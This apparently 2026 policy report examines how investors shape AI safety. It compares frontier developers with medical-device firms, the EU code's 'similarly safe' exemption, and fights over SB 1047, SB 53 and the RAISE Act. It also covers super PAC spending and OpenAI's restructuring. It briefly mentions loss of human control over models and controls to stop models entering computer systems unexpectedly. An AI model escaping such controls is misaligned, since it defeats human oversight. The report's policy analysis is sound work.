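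Some recalls of AI devices may reflect vigilance by the manufacturer. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's public database and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports of problems. They found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some of those companies may have found the fault themselves and corrected it before anyone complained. However, the researchers matched reports by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some.

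Investors could affect a company's willingness to announce a recall as much as they affect the quality of its products. A venture-backed company negotiating its sale has a strong reason to put off a recall until the deal is done, and a publicly traded company may worry that a recall would lower its share price. If investor pressure led a company to make worse devices and also to hide their faults, its recall rate could rise, fall or stay the same.

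Researchers could learn more from how long each company took to act than from how many recalls it had. The FDA publishes the dates of malfunction and injury reports in one database and the dates of recalls in another. A company that recalls a scanner a month after the first report of a wrong diagnosis is probably paying attention, but it has the same single recall on its record as a company that waits three years and 200 reports.

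## How far do AI developers resemble device firms?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, look quite unlike the typical device start-up. They get much of their money from other large companies or from profits, their investors have few votes, and neither the United States nor the European Union (EU) requires a regulator's approval before they release a model. But the EU does let them skip some work when a new model is much like an older one, which is similar enough to the predicate rule to merit a detailed comparison.

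### Who pays for the models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon supplied $50 billion, and the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank supplied $30 billion each. When the round closed, OpenAI (2026) announced that more than $3 billion of the remaining $12 billion had come from individuals investing through their banks, so other institutions supplied at most $9 billion, or about 7 percent of the total. These included venture firms such as Sequoia Capital, but also Microsoft, the University of California and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, so ten-year funds must have supplied less than that.

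SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for a stake of about 13 percent. Its investment looks more like venture money, because it went through a fund, Vision Fund 2. But SoftBank borrowed the last $10 billion by issuing bonds in September, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news report on its accounts. SoftBank therefore has its own deadline, since it must repay the bonds whatever happens to OpenAI's shares.

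Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied more on financial investors until it listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026. It had raised about $141 billion by October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amazon had put in about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, by the figures in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which together make 29 percent of the total. Much of the rest came from investment firms and sovereign funds. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the last private round brought in $65 billion.

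Ten-year funds may well have supplied a substantial part of that money, but their deadlines can't have been very pressing. Anthropic started in 2021, and a fund already in its fourth year when it invested then would still have been within its term when the shares began trading.

Meta and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can pay for their models out of advertising profits. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, can fund its AI division from the rest of its business, which includes renting computers to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In China, Alibaba pays for its own models, and DeepSeek began with money from its founder's hedge fund. Smaller Chinese labs such as Moonshot have raised money from outside investors, so they are probably the closest match to a venture-backed device company.

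### Computing bills instead of fund deadlines

Frontier developers are still in a hurry, but mainly because they have committed to spend so much on computing. Anthropic had $895.4 billion of these commitments and took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. The ratio is similar at OpenAI, which has more than $665 billion of commitments and revenue of about $50 billion a year (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Both companies are counting on very fast growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen about twelvefold in a year.

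Anthropic owes much of this money "regardless of actual usage", according to its prospectus. Lichtenberg reports minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, an average of about $2.3 billion a month. If safety tests delayed a new model by three months, Anthropic would owe the two companies about $7 billion over that period. It wouldn't waste all of that, since customers could use older models on the same computers. But a large fixed bill works much like a debt, and Bendig and colleagues summarize research in which companies with more debt had more product recalls.

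Anthropic, however, can withstand a delay much better than a start-up that runs out of money between funding rounds. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before the listing.

Some investors in AI developers also use staged financing. Amazon made $35 billion of its $50 billion investment depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). A device company often has to satisfy the FDA to get its next payment, so its investors have a reason to care what the safety regulator thinks. Amazon's reported conditions gave OpenAI no such reason. Amazon had paid the whole sum by August, according to Lee's *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (2026). OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027, so either it had reached the milestone or Amazon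 had waived the condition.

Cloud and chip companies also want different things from their investments than venture funds do. Nvidia makes money when developers buy chips, so a rule that slowed the training of new models could reduce its sales as well as the value of its stakes in developers. Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic but sells a rival model, Gemini, so it loses less than other shareholders if a Claude model is delayed. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes these stakes as hedges on the technology companies' own AI work. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. These investors lose little if one of the two delays a model and its customers move to the other, but they could lose more from a rule that delays both.

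### Who can overrule the founders

Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic but have no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

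A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI and alone appoints its board. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, though these figures may predate this year's funding rounds. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX.

Large investors still have some influence without votes. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computers, and together with Microsoft they handle about 44 percent of its sales through their cloud marketplaces. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, notes that if either Amazon or Google pulled back, Anthropic would lose both revenue and investor support.

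AI developers have many smaller investors with very little influence. OpenAI named 28 institutions that took part in its March funding round. A fund that invested $100 million at that valuation would own about 0.01 percent of the company. In Dyck and colleagues' data, fraud was more common at firms with many investors and at firms controlled by their founders. But investors without votes also can't easily rush a founder who wants another three months of testing.

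### Who approves a release

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose what it calls systemic risk. According to the European Commission, these are the few developers with the most advanced models. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to meet those duties, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool. Within the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

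Under the code, the developer itself decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must test the model, justify its decision in a report and, if the risks are too high, hold the model back. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, gets the report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has sent a shorter interim version. The developer does not need the office's approval to release the model.

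China comes closest to requiring approval. Since 2023, companies there have had to register generative AI services with the government before offering them to the public, though the review is mainly about content.

An AI developer in the US or Europe has no direct equivalent of the months a device maker spends waiting for the FDA. Investors who want a model released sooner would have to press the company to shorten its own tests, and outsiders can't see that as easily as they can see a device maker's choice between a 510(k) and a De Novo request.

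### The EU's version of a predicate

The EU code eases several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The table compares this provision with the 510(k).

| | 510(k) predicate | Safe reference model in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Nearly any device legally on sale, usually even after a recall | A model on sale before the code appeared, or one that has since passed a full risk assessment, provided there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable |
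| Whose product | Anyone's | The developer's own, or one it knows just as well, including the model's internal parameters |
| Purpose | Same intended use | No materially different way of causing the harm in question |
| Permitted differences | Any that raise no different questions of safety, with data to show the device is as safe and effective | Test scores no higher, apart from minor increases, and no known difference that could materially raise the risk |
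| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which explains its reasons to the AI Office |
| If the older product proves unsafe | The newer one normally stays on sale | Within six months, the developer finds another reference model or does the work it skipped |
| What the company usually avoids | A human trial | Tests by independent outsiders, public summaries and some updates to the regulator |

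The EU's conditions are stricter in most respects. An AI developer mostly has to use its own models as the reference, so it can't search the whole industry for a convenient one. It also has to make the comparison separately for each risk, so a new model might count as similarly safe on weapons risks but not on cyberattacks.

The EU code has the same gap for older products as US device law. Models already on sale in July 2025 qualify as a basis for comparison without having passed the full assessment, as surgical meshes from before 1976 did. The code is also weaker than US device law because it lets the company that benefits from the comparison make it.

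Small changes could add up across AI models as they do across devices. Suppose a reference model completes 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and each new model completes two percentage points more than the last. If the developer may compare each model with the previous one, every increase could count as minor, and the fifth new model would complete 50 percent of the tasks without outsiders having tested any of the five. If the developer must compare each model with the original, the difference will soon be too large to count as minor.

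The EU code seems to favor the stricter reading, because a newer reference model must have undergone the full assessment, and a model that underwent only part of it arguably doesn't qualify. However, the code doesn't explicitly bar a similarly safe model from serving as the next reference. The AI Office could clarify this with a sentence of guidance.

AI developers also have less reason to stretch the rule than device firms do. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough to test for most risks, and that a developer could spend another 20 advertising for qualified outsiders. Skipping both steps would save a developer about eight weeks, or less if it planned ahead, whereas a device firm saves about seven months by filing a 510(k) instead of a De Novo request.

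The biggest difference is that a device maker can do very well commercially with a product that resembles an existing one, whereas a frontier developer sells its best model as more capable than the last. That added capability disqualifies the model from the exemption, so the exemption should matter most for smaller and cheaper models. These are probably less dangerous, though they may also have a great many users.

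Developers' own safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards that apply at each level of capability, can contain similar shortcuts. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on similarly safe models in its sample framework for developers. Anthropic's framework of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment only when a model was notably more capable than the last one to have had one. A model met that threshold after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Because Anthropic measured from the last full assessment, a series of small upgrades would eventually have triggered a new one. The time limit was a useful addition that the 510(k) lacks.

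### Harm that is hard to count

When a heart valve fails, the hospital knows which patient had it and which company made it. Many harms from AI models leave no such record. If a chatbot gave 100 million people slightly wrong medical advice and one in a million became seriously ill as a result, there would be 100 victims. But they would be scattered among a far larger number of people who fell ill for other reasons, and probably no one would connect the cases.

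Under the EU code, developers have to search police reports, news stories and social media for serious incidents involving their models. Once they learn that a model was involved in a death, they have 10 days to report it, or 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They may also have to withdraw or recall a model, but they can't take back one that people have already downloaded. If a developer quietly corrects a model that runs on its own computers, outsiders may never learn about the fault. Researchers who wanted to repeat the studies of device recalls for AI models would have much worse data.

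AI could also do far more damage than any medical device. The EU code lists features that make a risk systemic, including harm that spreads faster than anyone can respond and harm that no one can reverse. The hypothetical company in the earlier example would have had nothing left to pay its victims. But Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so its owners could lose a lot if a court held it responsible for an accident of ordinary size, which gives them more reason than a start-up's investors to prevent one. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, however, the damage could exceed the company's value, and the owners would again bear only part of the loss.

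Developers seem to favor safety work that also improves their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback, which also makes a chatbot more helpful to customers. None was about dangers that arise when several AI systems interact. The count leaves out unpublished research and is more than two years old, so it is only weak evidence of what the companies do today.

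### Six predictions

The device evidence and the theory of investor incentives together suggest what we should see from investor-backed AI developers.

1. Developers will use the lightest route that a rule allows. This rests on measured device results, mainly the rise in small companies' submissions after the FDA lightened its rules. The prediction fails if developers pay for outside tests of most of the models that the EU code would let them exempt. If Google claims the exemption as often as OpenAI and Anthropic do, the prediction survives, but investors probably aren't the reason.

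2. Developers will rely on their earlier evaluations, and some faults will pass from one model to the next. The reliance is well documented for devices, the inheritance of faults much less so. Developers would refute the first half by running a full set of new tests on every model. The second half fails if models released on the strength of older tests cause no more serious incidents, for the same amount of use, than models with new ones.

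3. Faults will surface soon after release. This also rests on device data, since the first recalls of AI devices were concentrated early. A steady rate of serious incidents per million users over a model's first year would refute it. Early faults alone wouldn't show that investors had rushed the release.

4. Testing will get shorter before funding rounds and stock-market listings. This is theory, since the research on funds near their deadline didn't measure testing. Anthropic (2026) announced its first, confidential filing on June 1, less than six months before it listed, and OpenAI's turn should come in 2027. The prediction fails if models released during such periods get as much testing time as the same company's other models. OpenAI raised money so often in 2026 that it had few quiet months to compare, so changes at Google over the same period would be a useful check. A listing could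 also make a company more careful. Anthropic added new text on AI safety to its filing shortly before its shares went on sale, according to Rijo.

5. Funders will oppose binding rules that cause delay. This is mostly theory, although the US venture capital association did help to pay for the survey by Makower and colleagues. Cloud and chip companies might object more strongly than venture funds, because they could lose sales too. The prediction fails if major funders campaign for mandatory tests that would hold up a company they own. Support for a rule that mainly burdens its competitors wouldn't count against it.

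6. Founder control will weaken outside restraint. The evidence comes from fraud at venture-backed companies in general, so applying it to unsafe AI models is theory. It would be wrong if founder-controlled developers held back risky models more often, or for longer, than developers whose investors can overrule the management. Almost no frontier developer is of that second kind at the moment, so researchers would have to look for it among smaller AI companies.

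## How have AI investors acted on proposed safety laws?

Venture capitalists have opposed most of the binding safety laws that US legislators have proposed for frontier developers. The developers themselves have been much more divided. Anthropic, which relied heavily on outside money, has campaigned for regulation, while Meta, which funds its own models, has mostly resisted it.

### California's SB 1047

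California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Piper (2024), the bill required companies to test any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut it down. The final version also required yearly outside audits. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage. The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024), and most of the fight over it came afterwards.

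Two investors led the opposition. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the United States' lead in AI. Y Combinator, which funds early-stage start-ups, organized a letter that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reports that Y Combinator's head of public policy called the letter the voice of "Little Tech".

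The investors' trade group, the National Venture Capital Association, opposed the bill separately. Its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) complained of ambiguous standards and criminal penalties. It also warned that even a few start-ups leaving the state could hurt California's budget, which relies heavily on capital gains taxes.

Some of the opposition was misleading. The founders who signed Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Lovely calls this flatly untrue in *Lies and deception*. Early versions of the bill made developers certify some statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a deliberate lie. Wiener later removed the criminal penalty.

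Among the developers, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, said California should probably pass it.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was almost the opposite of Y Combinator's argument. The investors got the outcome they wanted, but it is hard to say how much their letters influenced it.

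### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. The group nevertheless recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on that recommendation.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Large frontier developers now have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not require audits or create new liability for disasters. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

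Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs acknowledged that the law made some allowance for start-ups, but said the biggest danger was that it set a precedent for states, rather than Congress, to govern a national market.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The law takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version.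 By then, some of OpenAI's investors and its president were funding a campaign against Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors.

### Overriding the states

Investors who dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them, which is called preemption. Andreessen Horowitz favored preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

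President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* says the order delivered a key industry priority against the wishes of most voters. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the industry still needed Congress to override those laws.

In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would combine federal safety rules with some preemption of state laws. Such a deal could benefit investors even if the federal rules were fairly strict, since a company would have to satisfy only one regulator. But *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November elections upended Republican plans for preemption.

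### Delay in Europe

Investors in Europe mostly asked for the rules to be delayed. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including the French developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. They made the request through the EU AI Champions Initiative. General Catalyst, an American venture firm with a stake in Mistral, had helped launch the initiative.

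The European Commission refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, including medical devices, would be delayed until August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026.

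The delay to the EU's AI Act did not cover frontier developers' duties, which had applied since August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the accompanying code of practice, while Meta refused. Mistral, which depends on outside investors, had asked for a pause and signed a few weeks later when it didn't get one.

### Money in the midterms

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. According to GZERO Media, the network raised $125 million. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* lists the venture capitalists Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale among its donors.

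The table, based mainly on Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, compares the main groups that spent money on AI policy.

| Group | Main donors | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | One national law and light rules | Lost every competitive race it entered |
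| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to an affiliated nonprofit); Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates | All 11 of their targets lost |

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not go toward elections. Amodei personally gave another $1 million to Public First's network. Urwin (2025), in *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future*, counts Meta's own super PACs among the groups opposing strict regulation.

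The safety side spent more on candidates. Gage reports that by November 6, groups opposed to strict rules had spent $27.9 million on races for Congress, while the other two camps had spent $44.4 million. A separate tracker run by the writer Molly White shows a total of $79 million. These figures are all well below the $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to political groups by September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Federal records of spending on candidates leave out state races, general advertising and staff, and Leading the Future ended the cycle with more than $20 million unspent.

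The two sides fought hardest over Bores, who ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in New York City. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which would still be 42 percent of the two networks' primary spending.

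Investors paid $8.1 million to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, may suit them less. Like Bores, Lasher campaigned on AI safety, but he also supports a moratorium on new data centers, which Bores does not. An article published by Encode, an advocacy group, quotes Dean Ball, whom OpenAI was about to hire as head of strategic futures. Ball wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

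In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Gage counts two more competitive races that the network entered and lost. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only South Carolina.

These results don't show how voters felt about safety laws. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so Republicans in close races might have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. For the same reason, the perfect record of the groups that set out to punish candidates is less impressive than it looks. The advertisements also often appealed to party loyalty. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one praising a Utah Democrat who "fought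 back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

The elections still matter for future AI law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes AI as a newly prominent issue and predicts that it will top the new Congress's agenda, with closer scrutiny of how companies test models before release. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will be a member of that Congress. Hashim thinks Congress may soon pass a law requiring tests and approval of the most powerful models, though Trump would have to sign it. Requiring approval before release would be the closest the US has come to regulating AI the way the FDA regulates medical devices. It would also be a much better test of the prediction that funders oppose rules that cause delay.

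Stock-market investors seemed to be concerned about data centers rather than safety laws. Technology shares fell sharply after the vote, in which 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against data centers. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) attributes the fall to fears that companies would build data centers more slowly.

### The White House accord

While Congress argued, President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29, 2026. The administration's task force met the companies on December 3 to set dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

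By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by that date how they will introduce internal controls, including ones to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by then.

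*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, and the published deadlines don't require a company to wait for the auditor before releasing a model.

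An investor with a deadline therefore has little reason to object. Google and Nvidia, which both own shares in other frontier developers, signed it themselves, but we can infer little from this about whether they would accept a law that could delay a release. The promises do carry some risk. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress and regulators.

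### Are the investors right?

Investors have a good argument that fixed compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If a law required every developer to employ ten safety specialists at $300,000 a year each, the $3 million cost would take 30 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.006 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. Evidence from medical devices supports this argument, since inexperienced companies responded most when the FDA lightened its rules.

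Rules written early may also require the wrong thing, which worried people who had no investments to protect. In a letter about SB 1047, House Science Committee Democrats objected that no standardized tests yet existed to show whether a model could cause critical harm. A vague requirement can delay a company by months without making anyone safer, as device makers found when the FDA was slow to publish its criteria.

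A large company might welcome a rule that it can easily afford to follow and a smaller rival can't. The rival's investors would then be right to suspect the large company's motives.

How much these arguments matter depends on which companies a law covers.

| Rule | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train, or that cost over $10 million to adapt from a covered model |
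| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as signed | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if they earn over $500 million a year |
| EU AI Act, frontier duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, unless they show that the model poses no systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Companies of any size |

The fixed-cost argument against the American laws is weak. Y Combinator normally invests $500,000 in a start-up, which would have to spend $100 million, 200 times that amount, on training a single model before SB 1047 applied to it. Under SB 53, the ten specialists would cost a company at the revenue threshold 0.6 percent of its revenue. SB 53 also places some lighter duties on developers with less revenue, but only if they have trained a very large model.

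The argument is much stronger against the EU's rules for high-risk uses, because they apply even to a five-person company that sells software for screening job applicants. It also applies to any threshold based only on computing power. If the price of computing fell by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in five years, and the law would gradually cover companies that legislators never meant to regulate.

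Start-ups could also suffer from a law that doesn't cover them, because many build their products on models that larger companies let anyone download. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports their fear that SB 1047 would lead companies like Meta to stop offering such models to avoid liability. This objection was more serious than the one about jail, and the thresholds don't address it. Wiener promised amendments to protect developers whose models other people had substantially changed.

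A venture fund also has a reason to dislike a law that exempts small companies, because it relies on rare, enormous successes, and those are the companies a $500 million threshold would cover. Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well as in small start-ups. A fund can therefore rationally oppose SB 53 even if none of its small companies will ever have to comply, but it is then defending its largest investments rather than Little Tech.

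The suspicion that incumbents support safety laws to burden their competitors doesn't fit SB 1047 very well, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. A rule that exempts small companies would also do little to hold them back. The suspicion is more plausible for SB 53. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little more of it, while a large competitor without one would have had more work to do.

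### Does ownership predict a company's position?

If investors' impatience determined what companies say about regulation, developers that depend on outside funding should oppose it more than those that can fund themselves. The table shows what five developers did.

| Company | Paid for its models mainly with | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investment | Cautiously favorable after amendments | Signed |
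| OpenAI | Outside investment | Opposed | Signed |
| xAI | Outside investment | Musk, its owner, was in favor | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Google | Its own profits | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Its own profits | Opposed | Refused |

Companies that relied on outside investors were, if anything, more favorable to SB 1047 than self-funded ones. Both companies that leaned toward the bill relied on outside investors, and both self-funded companies opposed it. But with only five companies, three of them investor-funded, two supporters picked at random would both be investor-funded 30 percent of the time. The two also had other motives. Anthropic sells itself as the careful developer, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI.

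The kind of funder predicts positions on safety laws better than the kind of company does. Venture investors have been fairly consistent. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, criticized SB 53 and favored preemption, and its founders helped fund the campaign against Bores. Few venture firms, if any, campaigned publicly for either California bill. This fits the idea that funds dislike rules that threaten their best investments, though it could also reflect the political views of a few very wealthy investors.

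Investors have not always been able to get their companies to share their position on a bill. Google opposed SB 1047, but Anthropic, in which it owned a large stake, came to accept it. Google's stake carried no votes, so it had no formal way to silence founders who wanted to be regulated. The same arrangement also keeps investors from restraining a reckless founder.

OpenAI has changed its position on safety laws while remaining dependent on outside money. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047. By the summer of 2026, according to Encode's article, it supported stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, while its president remained one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Encode also mentions the White House's growing interest in regulating frontier models, which may have persuaded OpenAI that some federal rules were coming anyway.

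## Have AI companies traded safety for money?

A company gives up little by taking a position on a bill, so the way it treats its own models is better evidence of what it will give up for money. OpenAI's investors helped reinstate its chief executive in 2023 and later made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a change to the company's legal structure. Several developers have also shortened their safety tests or weakened their promises, but how much investors influenced those decisions is mostly guesswork. Google, which funds its models from its own profits, has faced similar complaints.

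### Five days at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI's investors had no say in the decision. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat, and it learned of the firing only shortly before the public did. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to shareholders.

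Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

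The job offer, the letter and the pending sale are on record, but we can only infer how much the money mattered to the people who signed. An employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares had a good reason to sign even if she thought the board was right about Altman. But many employees also admired Altman, and the board had refused to give them a proper explanation. According to the letter, directors had told the company's executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

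It is also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, since a board that can't trust what it hears about safety can't supervise it, even if the board has no concerns about a particular product.

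Although the board held all the votes, investors helped to defeat it by making it easy for the company's staff and money to move elsewhere. There was no particular safety test or board decision to hold back a model for them to overrule.

### Billions of dollars with a deadline

When OpenAI first took outside money in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. First-round investors could make at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A cap like this can reduce how much risk an investor wants the company to take. Suppose a reckless plan has a 1 percent chance of returning 1,000 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing, while a careful plan reliably returns three times the investment. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns ten times the investment on average, so the investor prefers it. With a cap of 100, it returns only the original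 investment on average, so the investor prefers the careful plan.

Investors wanted the caps on their returns removed. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if the company didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, which would shrink to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. The milestone in this staged financing was a legal change that would let investors earn more, rather than approval from a safety regulator.

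OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could challenge the plan because they supervise charities. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. Investors got ordinary shares without caps. The attorneys general agreed not to object in return for several safety commitments. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit can stop a model's release, and the committee's chair does not sit on the company's board.

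The deadline and the sums that depended on it are well documented, and they show that investors used money to change how a frontier developer is organized. There is no public evidence that the investors asked for weaker safety rules. The gamble above suggests that owners with uncapped returns will tolerate more risk, but that is theory, and regulators set their conditions partly to prevent it.

### A week to test a model

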